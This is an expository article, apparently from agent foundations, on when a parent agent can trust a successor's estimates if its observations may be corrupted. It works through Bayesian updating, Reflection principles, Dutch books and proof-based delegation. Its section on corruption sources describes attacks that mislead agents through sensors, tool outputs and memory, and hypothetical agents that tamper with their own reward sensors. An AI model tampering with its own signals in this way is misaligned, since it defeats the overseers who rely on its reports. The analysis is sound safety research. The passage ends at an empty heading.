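# Trusting a successor's updated estimates when its observations may be corrupted

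## Handing a decision to a successor that will see other evidence

In decision theory and agent foundations (the study of how reasoning and acting systems work and when they can rely on one another), the problem of trusting a successor arises whenever one agent authorises another to act on evidence that the first will never see. The first agent, called the parent, may be a person, a firm or a program. The second, called the successor, may be a machine, a sub-program or the parent itself at a later date. The successor observes something, updates its probabilities and takes the action that now looks best. The parent has to decide in advance whether to allow this.

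The successor observes the world through an evidence channel, which consists of instruments, cables, software, messages from other agents, and the successor's own memory. The channel delivers readings, which can be wrong by accident or because someone made them wrong deliberately. A successor that reasons flawlessly from a wrong reading may still do great damage.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the wider problem robust delegation. They argue that for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, building a successor is much like keeping its own goals steady over time, since its future self is one more object in the environment. Their human analogy is royal succession. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that an agent that sees its later versions as part of the environment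 has to convince itself that they will choose well, which some standard models take for granted.

### Why the parent cannot look up the action in advance

The most direct check would be to predict what the successor will do in every situation it might meet and see whether the parent approves. Two separate problems make this difficult.

One reason a parent can't predict all its successor's choices is that the successor may be smarter. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies it to delegation, arguing that a parent that could check its successor's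 choice in every scenario would already know those choices, so the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Engineers might verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war is a different kind of task. A reader commenting on the Arbital page objects that a patient person could work through Deep Blue's computations on paper, so the gap is one of speed. That is fair, but it helps the parent little, because the parent would get the answer long after the successor had acted.

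The parent can have a justified belief about the outcome without forecasting the steps. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an onlooker would assign to Deep Blue's next move. The onlooker's move forecasts are therefore the same for both players, but the onlooker gives them very different chances of winning. Confidence in Deep Blue must rest on something other than predicted moves, and Arbital's *Vingean reflection* attributes it to the programmers' understanding of how the machine searched through possible continuations.

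The other obstacle is that the evidence has not arrived yet, which would be a problem even if parent and successor were equally clever. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) models a successor as a function from observations to actions. A parent that has read the whole function knows what the successor would do on each observation, but not which observation will come. People often face the same uncertainty. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a driver plans the route to a new city and leaves the individual steps to a later self.

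The parent also cannot easily write out the best response to every reading because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, there are far more ways to react to observations than there are actions. With one two-valued sensor and two possible actions, there are four policies for choosing an action based on the reading. With ten such sensors, there are 1,024 combinations of readings and 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, a number 309 digits long. So the parent ends up judging the successor's procedure for observing, updating on what it observes, and deciding.

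### Probability, expected utility and one machine

A probability, in this setting, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is in a claim; philosophers also call it a credence. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An agent that conditionalizes replaces its old probabilities, on learning something, by its old probabilities conditional on what it has learned. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

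$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose a machine is sound with probability 0.6 and faulty with probability 0.4. Running it is worth +100 if it is sound and −200 if it is faulty, and stopping it is worth 0. Without further evidence, the expected value of running it is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so the parent should stop the machine. Running it is better only if the probability that it is sound exceeds two thirds.

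A successor now decides after looking at a sensor that shows green for 90% of sound machines and red for 90% of faulty ones. Green appears with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Sound machines contribute 0.54 of that, so after seeing green, the successor's probability that the machine is sound is 0.54 / 0.58, or 0.931. The other row is calculated in the same way.

| Reading | Probability of the reading | Probability of soundness afterwards | Expected utility of running | Successor's choice |
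|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.58 | 0.931 | 79.3 | Run |
| Red | 0.42 | 0.143 | −157.1 | Stop |

The figures 79.3 and −157.1 are later estimates, the expected utilities that the successor assigns to an action after its observation. Before the observation, delegation is worth 0.58 × 79.3 + 0.42 × 0 = 46. Here the parent can list all four policies and compare them. Always running is worth −20, always stopping is worth 0, running only on green is worth 46, and running only on red is worth −66.

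The gain from checking the sensor is an instance of a general result. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is some chance that the evidence will change the best choice. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, presents this as the Value of Information Theorem. After any reading, the successor can still take the action the parent would have fixed in advance, so the best action after each reading is worth at least as much as the fixed one, and this still holds when averaged over the readings. The proof requires that the agent conditionalizes and maximises expected utility, and that the observation is free and does not itself disturb the thing at stake (here, the machine).

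This arithmetic is easy partly because the case is tiny. According to LessWrong, unpredictability can disappear in a domain so simple and closed that the best play is already known, and the sensor is such a domain. The abstract of MIRI's *New report* (2015) states that the usual framework of expected utility maximisation fails to capture the need to reason abstractly about successors that outthink their parents. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the classical theory assumes an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and such an agent could compute its successor's policy in advance. Because the machine example is so simple, it sets this obstacle aside and isolates the second one, missing evidence.

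Fallenstein and Soares write the parent's sum in a form that leaves room for breakdowns. Simplifying their notation, if the parent installs a successor with policy π, its expected utility is

$$P(*)\,U_* + \sum_{o} P(o)\, EU(o, \pi(o)).$$

The sum runs over the observations o the successor might make, each weighted by its probability. The first term covers the case, marked by the asterisk, in which the successor does not operate by observing and then acting. Soares mentions cosmic rays, unexpected failures and other agents as possible causes. A successor that sees a false green still observes and acts as designed, so the false green belongs inside the sum, where it changes what the observation is evidence of. Allowing for breakdowns in the first term therefore does not account for corrupted readings.

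### Where corruption comes from

A sensor that errs one time in ten isn't necessarily corrupted, because the successor's calculations already allow for those errors. Here, corruption means any difference between the readings the successor receives and those the sensor would have delivered with only its expected errors. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) draw a similar distinction in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents that learn from a numerical reward. They separate the true reward from the observed one and relate the two by a corruption function. They note that ordinary noise is an easier problem, since corruption can push the observed value consistently in one direction.

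Faults are the first source of corrupted observations. In October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed after a misaligned sensor fed wrong readings of the wing's angle to the airflow (the angle of attack) into an automated system that pushes the nose down, as Bellamy (2019) reports from the final investigation. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the investigation attributed the loss of control to erroneous input from a single angle-of-attack source. On both flights, the automated system responded to the readings as it was designed to. For software agents in industry, *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) lists more ordinary faults of this kind, including unit errors, stale references and several sources that share one hidden cause.

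Memory can also mislead a successor without any attack, because the parent itself can be the source of the error. In an experiment in *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), a parent model saw only the early part of the evidence and wrote a note naming the wrong leader among several categories of transactions. A sub-agent then inherited the note. One copy of a full, authoritative note with running totals was enough to harm a model of 1.7 billion parameters, but a brief note without the totals made no net difference to any model tested.

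The second source of corruption is an adversary. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it manipulated the process, so the plant appeared normal to both operators and alarm routines. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyzes the attack. Closer to the machine example, *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies AI maintenance agents. An attacker can perturb their sensor readings to suppress the repair of a failing machine or force the replacement of a healthy one.

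Today's language-model agents offer attackers many more openings than a gauge does. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) documents that these agents take in tool outputs, web pages, logs and messages from other agents, often without verifying them. An attacker can therefore mislead an agent through its inputs without altering the reasoning model. *Artificial Id* (2026) adds that a change planted in memory can keep influencing behaviour long after the input that caused it has gone.

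The third source of corruption is the successor itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that stops driving after it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more direct hypothetical case, in which an agent modifies its reward sensor to show the maximum whatever happens. In the extreme case, a "delusion box", the agent controls everything it observes. These examples depend on what the agent is trying to maximise. An agent that cares about the machine, and needs its sensor to look after the machine, has a reason to keep the sensor accurate.

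The sources of corruption can overlap. In the 2017 work on corrupted rewards, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The short circuit is a fault, but if the robot then goes back to the shower on purpose, that is tampering, meaning corruption caused by an agent.

The source of corruption matters to the parent because it determines which readings go wrong, and when. A loose wire can fail whether or not anything depends on the reading. An adversary can wait until the machine is faulty to send a false green reading. Tampering by the successor depends on what it wants and what it can access, and the parent has some influence over both when it chooses the design. A single probability of corruption doesn't capture these differences, even if it is measured carefully.

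### Bad evidence, bad reasoning and changed goals

Suppose the machine is faulty and an uncorrupted sensor would have shown red, but the successor runs the machine anyway. This could happen in at least three ways, and the parent sees the same loss in each.

Three different failures could lead the successor to run the machine. In the first, the channel corrupts the evidence and delivers green. The successor has the right goal and reasons correctly, so it computes a probability of 0.931 that the machine is sound and expects 79.3 from running it. In the second, the channel delivers red, but the successor swaps the probabilities of sound and faulty. It then believes the machine is sound with probability 0.857 and expects 57 from running it. In the third, the channel delivers red and the successor correctly computes a probability of 0.143 that the machine is sound, but it now counts a ruined machine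 as a loss of 10 instead of 200, so it values running at about +5.7.

A separate literature covers changes to an agent's goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask whether an agent that can rewrite itself would want to, and raise the worry that it might replace its goals with ones that are easier to achieve. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish interference with the reward function from interference with the information fed into it, and give separate remedies for each.

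A subtler failure can occur when a new predictive model encodes the same belief differently, even if no reading is false and the goal is unchanged. For example, the old model may encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement may encode it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the pair in the old way will then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the environment has changed.

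A parent with access to the successor's code can, in principle, check it for the arithmetical slip and the altered utility, but the false green leaves no trace in the code. In the machine example, the parent uses the 90% accuracy twice, to calculate how likely green is and what green is worth when it appears. The successor relies on the same 90%. If green lights up for some other reason, the successor will still arrive at 0.931, expect 79.3 and run the machine. What must the parent believe about how the sensor's readings are produced before it can count on the 46?

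## When today's expectation should match the successor's later one

The parent reached the figure of 46 by averaging estimates that the successor has not made yet. To count on it, the parent has to treat each of those estimates as correct in the case where it arises. Philosophers have mostly studied this attitude in people thinking about their own future selves, under the name Reflection, a principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

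$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r,$$

where $P_0$ is the agent's present credence, $P_1$ its credence at some later time, A any claim and r a number. Someone who supposes that tomorrow they will be 80% confident of rain should, on that supposition, be 80% confident of rain now. In a delegation, $P_0$ belongs to the parent and $P_1$ to the successor.

The parent usually doesn't know which credence the successor will reach, so it has to average the possible ones, weighted by their probability. In the machine example, the successor's credence in soundness will be 0.931 after green and 0.143 after red, and 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.143 = 0.60, the parent's present credence. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, state Reflection in this averaged form and note that it always holds under standard Bayesian updating. The averaged form is a weaker test than the equation above,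 because a successor that became certain of soundness after green and fell to 0.048 after red would also average 0.60, despite being overconfident in both cases.

The averaging rests on the law of total expectation. For any quantity X, and any list of readings e of which exactly one will occur,

$$E[X] = \sum_e P(e)\,E[X \mid e].$$

If X is the utility of running the machine, the sum is 0.58 × 79.3 + 0.42 × (−157.1) = 46 − 66 = −20, the value that the parent already gave to running it. If X is the utility of whatever the successor does, the red term becomes 0 and the sum is 46. The law holds for any probabilities, so corruption can't break it. But the conditional expectations in it are all the parent's own. The parent may use the successor's estimate after green in the sum only if it has reason to think that estimate will equal its own expectation given green.

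### What free evidence is worth

Good's 1967 theorem, that free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of a decision, gives the parent its reason to let the successor look at all. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and points to earlier versions, among them an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. In a slightly simplified notation, let

$$f(a,e) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(e \mid h)\,u(a,h)$$

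be the amount that action a contributes to expected utility through the cases where reading e appears. Here h runs over the hypotheses, sound and faulty, and u(a, h) is the utility of the action if h is true. An agent that acts without looking has to choose one action for all readings, while an agent that looks can choose one for each. The proof comes down to the inequality

$$\sum_e \max_a f(a,e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e f(a,e).$$

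Running the machine contributes 46 to the expected value through green readings and −66 through red ones, while stopping contributes 0 through either. Without seeing the reading, the best choice is to stop, which yields 0, because always running would yield 46 − 66 = −20. Seeing the reading first makes it possible to run on green and stop on red, which yields 46 + 0 = 46. This gain is only an expected one, and a free reading can still mislead in a particular case.

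The theorem requires more than a free observation that leaves the machine undisturbed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add dynamic consistency, which means roughly that the agent later chooses as it planned to. They also cite Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that information can do harm when other people react to one's acquiring it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, add that the agent must know beforehand that it will conditionalize, because the calculation assumes a particular choice after each reading. They cite Geanakoplos's list of habits that destroy the benefit, including forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking a signal at face value. The agent does not have to be certain of its evidence, however. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to agents who update on uncertain information, such as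 a glimpse of a lamp in bad light.

A less obvious condition is that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with sixty unmarked positions that an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand points at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the glance makes an even position two-thirds likely when the true one is odd, and it misleads in the same way when the true one is even. An observer who may buy a 60-cent bet on either odd or even, paying a dollar if it wins, will reliably buy the losing one after looking. Ahmed and Salow grant that it is an open question whether observers always know what their evidence is. If they don't, an agent who conditionalizes can arrange experiments guaranteed to raise its own credence in some claim, a result of Salow's that Gallow reports in *Updating for Externalists*.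 A successor that stores each reading as either "green" or "red" avoids overlapping evidence, as long as it can tell which word it has stored.

### Two conditions that make the estimates agree

Briggs keeps Reflection but restricts it, and proves the restricted version, Qualified Reflection, from the ordinary rules of probability. The proof makes three background assumptions. The agent knows its own present credences, it is certain that conditionalizing is the right way to update, and the things it might learn in total form a partition, a list $B_1, \dots, B_n$ of which exactly one is true. Under those assumptions Reflection holds for a claim A if, for every B on the list,

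(i) $P_0\big(P_0(A \mid B) = P_1(A \mid B)\big) = 1$, and

(ii) $P_0\big(B \mid P_1(B) = 1\big) = 1$.

Clause (i) is about reasoning, and it holds when the parent is certain that, given B, the successor will have the same credence in A that the parent's own probabilities prescribe. Clause (ii) is about evidence, and it holds when the parent is certain that the successor will become certain only of things that are true.

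To follow the proof, write $L_B$ for "the successor becomes certain of B". The successor ends up with credence r in A when it has learned one of the propositions that lead it to r. These cases exclude one another, so the parent's credence in A, given that the successor reaches r, is a weighted average over them:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=r) = \frac{\sum_B P_0(A \mid L_B)\,P_0(L_B)}{\sum_B P_0(L_B)},$$

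with both sums running over the propositions B that lead to r. By clause (ii), whenever the successor learns B, B is true. The converse holds too. If B were true and the successor had learned some other item on the list, that item would be false, which clause (ii) excludes. The parent can therefore replace $L_B$ by B throughout. By clause (i), each $P_0(A \mid B)$ in the sum equals the credence that the successor reaches on learning B, which is r. What remains is

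$$\frac{\sum_B r\,P_0(B)}{\sum_B P_0(B)} = r.$$

The same steps work for expected utility, which is what the parent needs. Let $U_a$ be the utility that action a would bring and $V_1(a)$ the successor's later estimate of it. Suppose that clause (i) holds for every claim on which $U_a$ depends, and that parent and successor attach the same utilities to outcomes. Then after learning B the successor's estimate is $E_0[U_a \mid B]$, the parent's own conditional expectation, and averaging over the propositions that lead to an estimate v gives

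$$E_0[U_a \mid V_1(a) = v] = v.$$

On the supposition that the successor will value running the machine at 79.3, the parent should value it at 79.3 as well.

Shared utilities are an extra condition, since Briggs deals only with credences. London and Mohseni propose a parallel principle for an agent that thinks harder about its own values. The utility it now gives an act should equal the utility it expects to give that act afterwards. A successor that has come to count a ruined machine as a loss of 10 instead of 200 violates this principle, at least if the parent expected the change, and its estimates then rest on different utilities from the parent's. The successor that swaps the probabilities of sound and faulty violates clause (i). The false green is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what the successor thinks it has learned from a green light.

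When both clauses hold, Reflection can require people to give up confidence they would rather keep. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who believes in a groundbreaking hypothesis but knows that most scientists in that position justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. If the scientist expects those doubts to come from sound reasoning on true, unmisleading evidence, they should be less confident now. Likewise, a parent that expects its successor to become more pessimistic about the machine for good reasons should already be more pessimistic itself.

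### A drug and a set of replaced memories

Most of the standard counterexamples to Reflection describe a later self that nobody should trust, and Qualified Reflection has to exclude these cases. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it can predict that they will be 99% confident, but that prediction isn't evidence that they can fly.

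Briggs considers two ways the drug might work. It might distort reasoning, so that the later self draws an absurd conclusion from ordinary evidence. Clause (i) then fails, because the later credence differs from the one the present self would assign on the same evidence. Or the drug might leave reasoning intact but plant a false belief that would justify the conclusion, for instance that God has announced that the person can fly. Before taking the drug, the person might agree that such an announcement would make flight 99% likely. Clause (i) then holds, but clause (ii) fails, because the later self will be certain of the announcement whether or not it happened. For cases between full trust and none, Briggs derives a correction, Distorted Reflection, which subtracts the expected excess from the later credence.

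An observer who saw only the final 99% could not tell the two versions apart. One who inspected the reasoning would find a fault only in the first, because the person in the second reasons correctly.

A stranger case, Shangri-La, comes from Arntzenius's *Some problems for conditionalization and reflection* (2003, reprinted in 2016). Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller reaches the city by the mountains or by the sea. A traveller who goes by the mountains keeps the memories of that route. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks replace the memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path is certain of being there, yet knows that on arrival the right credence in having come by the mountains will be one half, because the memories would be the same either way.

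The traveller who takes the mountain path keeps an accurate memory of it, but that memory is useless on arrival. Briggs places this failure of Reflection under clause (i), because the later self will not hold the credence that the traveller's evidence on the path supports. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) amends Reflection for such losses by having the agent defer to what an adviser would believe if also given the agent's extra evidence. If the arriving traveller could be given the evidence from the path, they would again be certain of having taken the mountain route. Before the toss, however, the traveller's credence in that route was one half, the same as on arrival, so Reflection holds between those two times. A successor's estimates can therefore match its parent's expectations exactly even though the successor has learned nothing.

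### Doubting a successor without contradicting oneself

If the parent may refuse to follow a later estimate, it has to answer Van Fraassen's argument that refusing is irrational. He argued that anyone who violates Reflection is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens.

Suppose the parent thinks there is a 50% chance that the successor will become 90% confident that the machine is sound, but would itself be only 70% confident if that happened. The two bet from one account. The parent sells a bookmaker a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if the machine is sound. The sale is cancelled unless the successor reaches 90%. The parent also bets the bookmaker $10 at even odds that the successor will reach 90%. If it does, the successor buys the ticket back for $90, so the account loses $20 on the ticket and wins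 $10 on the side bet. If it doesn't, the ticket sale is cancelled and the account loses the side bet, so it is down $10 either way.

People have drawn different lessons from this. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that some authors find Reflection so implausible that they fault the method of arguing from bets made at different times. Rejecting that method would also remove one of the main defences of conditionalization. Christensen held that one person's beliefs at different times need not agree any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs replies that an agent cannot plan without some agreement between its earlier and later selves, and delegation is this kind of planning. Van Fraassen (1995) later defended Reflection without using Dutch books.

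Briggs's own solution is to separate incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both P and not-P cannot be right, but someone who believes "I hold contradictory beliefs" may well be right, and that belief is not itself contradictory. Briggs sorts Dutch books in the same way, by holding fixed the bets the agent actually makes and checking whether they would lose in every possible situation, including those where the agent's credences were different. If the successor does not reach 90%, only the ticket sale and the side bet take place. Those two bets would have brought in $80 if the successor had reached 90% and the machine had been faulty. Because the bets don't lose in every situation, the parent is self-doubting rather than incoherent. The corresponding bets against someone who violates conditionalization do lose in every situation, assuming the agent cannot mistake its evidence.

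Mahtani's *Diachronic Dutch Books* offers a counterexample to this test. Suppose that someone eating spaghetti suspects that they will later forget the meal and rely only on the fact that they eat spaghetti one night in ten. By Briggs's standard, this self-doubt is reasonable. But if the diner will also know their own credence later, perhaps because someone offers them a bet on the meal, that knowledge becomes part of the evidence the test holds fixed. The bets then lose in every remaining situation, so the test counts the diner as incoherent. Yet knowing one's own credence could hardly make a reasonable doubt unreasonable. In correspondence, Briggs accepted that the diner is incoherent, arguing that a coherent agent must be certain that it will conditionalize. Mahtani thinks this requirement is too strict, because someone who quickly works through a chess position and gets it right, without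 being quite sure of it, is not incoherent.

The objection matters for artificial successors because a program that logs its own probabilities has this self-knowledge. It weakens the test but not Qualified Reflection, whose proof doesn't use bets. The parent also still has a simpler defence, which is that a 70% credence in soundness, given that the successor reaches 90%, breaks no rule of probability and is correct if the parent has grounds to think the successor overconfident.

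The wider debate over whether an agent's present credence should match its expected later one is still unsettled. Zollman and Dorst describe an agent that will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads, and will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Its present credence in heads is 0.5, but its expected later credence is 0.75. If it stays at 0.5 because it gives up something it was certain of, a bookmaker can exploit it under all three sets of betting rules they examine. If it stays there because it does not know its own credences, a bookmaker cannot exploit it under one set of rules, and the result under the other two depends on whether it reliably acts on those credences. They stop short of calling such an agent irrational.

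Mahtani also argues that the original spaghetti story, in which the diner is certain to forget, refutes Reflection only if the principle means that anyone who foresees a later credence must adopt it now. The principle might instead mean that one should avoid foreseeing a credence while rejecting it. This second reading fits delegation well, because a parent can avoid that combination by declining to build the successor, while the diner may have no way to avoid it.

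### Updating on facts and updating on readings

One successor design treats a green lamp as proof that the machine is sound. After green, its credence in soundness goes to 1 and it values running the machine at 100. The parent knows that only 93.1% of green lights come from sound machines, so clause (ii) fails even though nobody has interfered with the sensor. The successor makes the same choices as before, running on green and stopping on red, so delegation is still worth 46, but its estimates would lead the parent to expect 0.58 × 100 = 58. With more options, the error affects choices too. If a buyer offered 90 for the machine after a green light, this successor would refuse and keep something worth 79.3.

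In the other design, the successor takes a green lamp to mean only that the sensor reads green, which is true whatever state the machine is in. It then calculates how likely the machine is to be sound given that reading, and arrives at 0.931 and 79.3, as the parent would. This works even if the sensor can be wrong, as long as the successor has an accurate record of the reading and a correct model of how readings arise.

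Ahmed and Salow show how little truthfulness this requires, using the example of a tipster who forecasts whether the horse Red Rum will win. The listener only needs an opinion about how likely a win is given each forecast. With that opinion, listening for free can never lower the expected value of an even bet. If the listener knew that the tipster was always wrong, the forecasts would be as useful as if the listener knew they were always right.

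Schoenfield's *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* gives the general rule that an agent who learns P maximises expected accuracy by conditionalizing on the proposition that it has learned P. This is the same as conditionalizing on P when the agent is sure to learn P exactly when P is true. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, takes up Rescorla's observation that the usual arguments for conditionalizing assume that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew defines the agent's plan on events of the form "I become certain of E", and uses a Dutch book to show that the present credences must be some weighted average of the possible later ones.

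Meeting that requirement does not show that a sensor is reliable. Suppose the parent suspects that the lamp may be stuck on green. The successor does not share this suspicion, so it will still end at 0.931 or 0.143. The parent's 0.60 lies between those values, so the requirement is still met. But the parent now gives green a probability above 58%, so the average of the two possible later credences, weighted by the parent's probabilities for them, is above 0.60.

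If the lamp is stuck on green, a green reading carries no information, so the probability of soundness after green is 0.6 and running the machine is worth −20. Clause (ii) holds for the reading, because the successor accurately recorded that the lamp showed green. But if the parent knows about the fault and the successor does not, clause (i) fails, because the parent's credence in soundness given green is 0.6 and the successor's is 0.931. The parent can see this mismatch and withhold its trust.

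If neither of them knows, both clauses hold according to the parent's own probabilities. Qualified Reflection then requires the parent to agree with 0.931, and the parent expects 46 from a delegation that is worth −20. Coherence does not reveal the mistake, because the parent and successor both make it. On Lion Air flight 610, the misaligned sensor did deliver the readings on which the software acted, so a perfect log of them would not have protected the flight. Updating on readings therefore makes clause (ii) easier to satisfy, but makes the result depend more on the model. This is usually worthwhile because a model can allow for an unreliable sensor, but it helps only with the failures that somebody thought to include.

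Neither design satisfies clause (ii) if the successor's memory is altered. Good treated stored evidence as a record, and consulting it as another observation. Suppose the lamp shows red, but something changes the stored entry to green before the successor decides. A successor that updates on the machine's soundness then becomes certain of something false about the machine, and one that updates on the reading becomes certain of something false about the lamp.

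The successor could go a step further and update only on the fact that its memory now contains the entry "green". That fact is true however the entry got there, but the successor's model must then account for memory as well as the sensor. The informed traveller in Shangri-La does this correctly and ends up with a credence of one half. This approach fails if the corruption also alters the model. If the stored 90% and 10% are swapped, a genuine green leads to an estimate of 0.143 instead of 0.931, so clause (i) fails too. Checking the model against a copy in the same memory would not help, because the copy could have been altered as well.

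## What a proof about the successor covers and what it leaves assumed

A parent that can read the successor's program can ask for a mathematical proof that the program reasons as it should, rather than assume that it does. Several theorems in agent foundations concern agents that build a successor only if they can prove that doing so is safe. The premises of these theorems show where the evidence channel matters.

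### An untrusted search and a small checker

Fallenstein and Soares divide such an agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester searches for an action that improves on a fallback, a default action that the designers choose in advance. Doing nothing is a natural fallback, since it is unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester can be large and opaque, and nobody has to trust it. It passes each proposal to the verifier with a formal proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The verifier is a simple program that checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the fallback.

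In the machine example, the fallback is to stop the machine, which is worth 0. After a green light, running the machine is worth 79.3, so the suggester can propose running it and prove that this value is at least 0. After a red light, running is worth −157.1, so there is no valid proof for it and the machine stops.

A verifier like this also rejects good actions for which the suggester finds no proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no checker can avoid every kind of mistake. If a checker always reaches a verdict on whether a proposed program is better than the current one, someone can write a program that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The checker must therefore either accept a bad program or reject a good one. Letting it use randomness and err up to a third of the time doesn't remove the problem.

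The guarantees hold again if the checker only has to compare scores on a test of limited length, for a limited number of proposals. But they then apply only to the test score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of upgrades in which that score rises at every step while the true score falls. The suggester-verifier design instead rejects some good actions so that it never accepts a bad one, as long as the expected utilities in its proofs are correct.

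### The Löbian obstacle

If the proposed action is to build a successor with its own verifier, the parent has to rely on proofs it has not seen. It needs to prove that whenever the successor's verifier accepts a proof, the conclusion is true. If both agents use the same formal theory, this amounts to the theory proving its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if this claim is provable, then it is true" must already prove the claim itself. The parent could then prove that every action, including running the machine after a red light, is at least as good as the successor's fallback. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle, and it prevents a proof-based agent from approving even an obviously safe successor that reasons exactly as it does.

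Giving each successor a slightly weaker theory is a partial remedy, but an agent that starts seven levels up can then rewrite itself only seven times. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as ruling out full certification of a successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports losing interest in the approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough. All of this work concerns the successor's logic, and a parent that completely overcame the obstacle would still have to deal with the possibility that the successor's evidence is corrupted.

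### Soares's proof and its premises

Soares places both agents in a causal graph, a diagram in which the nodes are variables and the arrows run from causes to effects. The parent occupies a node A, where it makes an observation o. One of its possible actions, a, programs another node, A′, with a policy π′. The successor at A′ will receive an observation O′ from a finite set and take the action that π′ assigns to it. The parent may build this successor only if it can prove the licensing condition

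$$E[U \mid O=o,\ do(A:=a)] \;\ge\; E[U \mid O=o,\ do(A:=\pi_{fb}(o))].$$

Here U is utility and $\pi_{fb}$ is the parent's fallback policy. The expression do(A := a) means that the parent sets its action to a, rather than learning that the action was a. Four premises are enough for the proof.

| Premise | What it states | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Code | On every observation, the successor takes either its own fallback action or an action with a proof that it is at least as good | The successor's program |
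| Soundness | Whatever is provable in the successor's theory is true | The formal theory |
| Fallback | The successor's fallback policy is worth at least as much as the parent's | The world |
| Installation | Once the parent has acted, A′ is certain to behave as π′ | The world |

The installation premise rules out a breakdown, so the parent can value delegation using Fallenstein and Soares's sum without its first term. Each possible observation o′ contributes its probability times the expected utility of the action π′(o′).

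The code premise leaves two cases for each o′. If the successor takes its fallback action, the term equals what the fallback would bring. If it takes another action, there is a proof that this action is at least as good as the fallback, and the soundness premise ensures that what was proved is true. So no term, and therefore not the sum, is worse than it would be under the successor's fallback. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's by the fallback premise, so the licensing condition holds. In the machine example, the sum is again 46, and the parent's fallback is worth 0.

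Soares also relaxes the installation premise, because something might prevent A′ from running the intended policy. The parent then has to show that the successor's fallback is still good enough after allowing for the risk of a failed installation. Suppose 1% of installations fail and each failure ruins the machine, for a loss of 200. Using the successor's fallback, the parent's sum is 0.01 × (−200) + 0.99 × 0 = −2, which is below 0, so the proof fails even though delegation is worth about 43.5. The condition is this strict because it includes only the value of the successor's fallback, not the gain from running the machine on green.

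The proof uses the observation O′ only through the parent's probability for each value it might take and the parent's expected utility for each action given that value. Because the comparison holds separately for every observation, wrong probabilities for green and red cannot reverse it as long as the expected utilities are right. The conclusion therefore depends on whether running the machine after a green light is really worth at least 0.

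A proof can show that the successor's program records a reading as it arrives, applies Bayes' rule correctly, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, but it cannot show that the sensor has the 90% accuracy that the program assumes. Fallenstein and Soares make the same point about their own version, in which the expected-utility function contains nearly all of the agent's model of the environment. None of the four premises covers how O′ gets its value, because the model already specifies that.

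### Three causal graphs for one sensor

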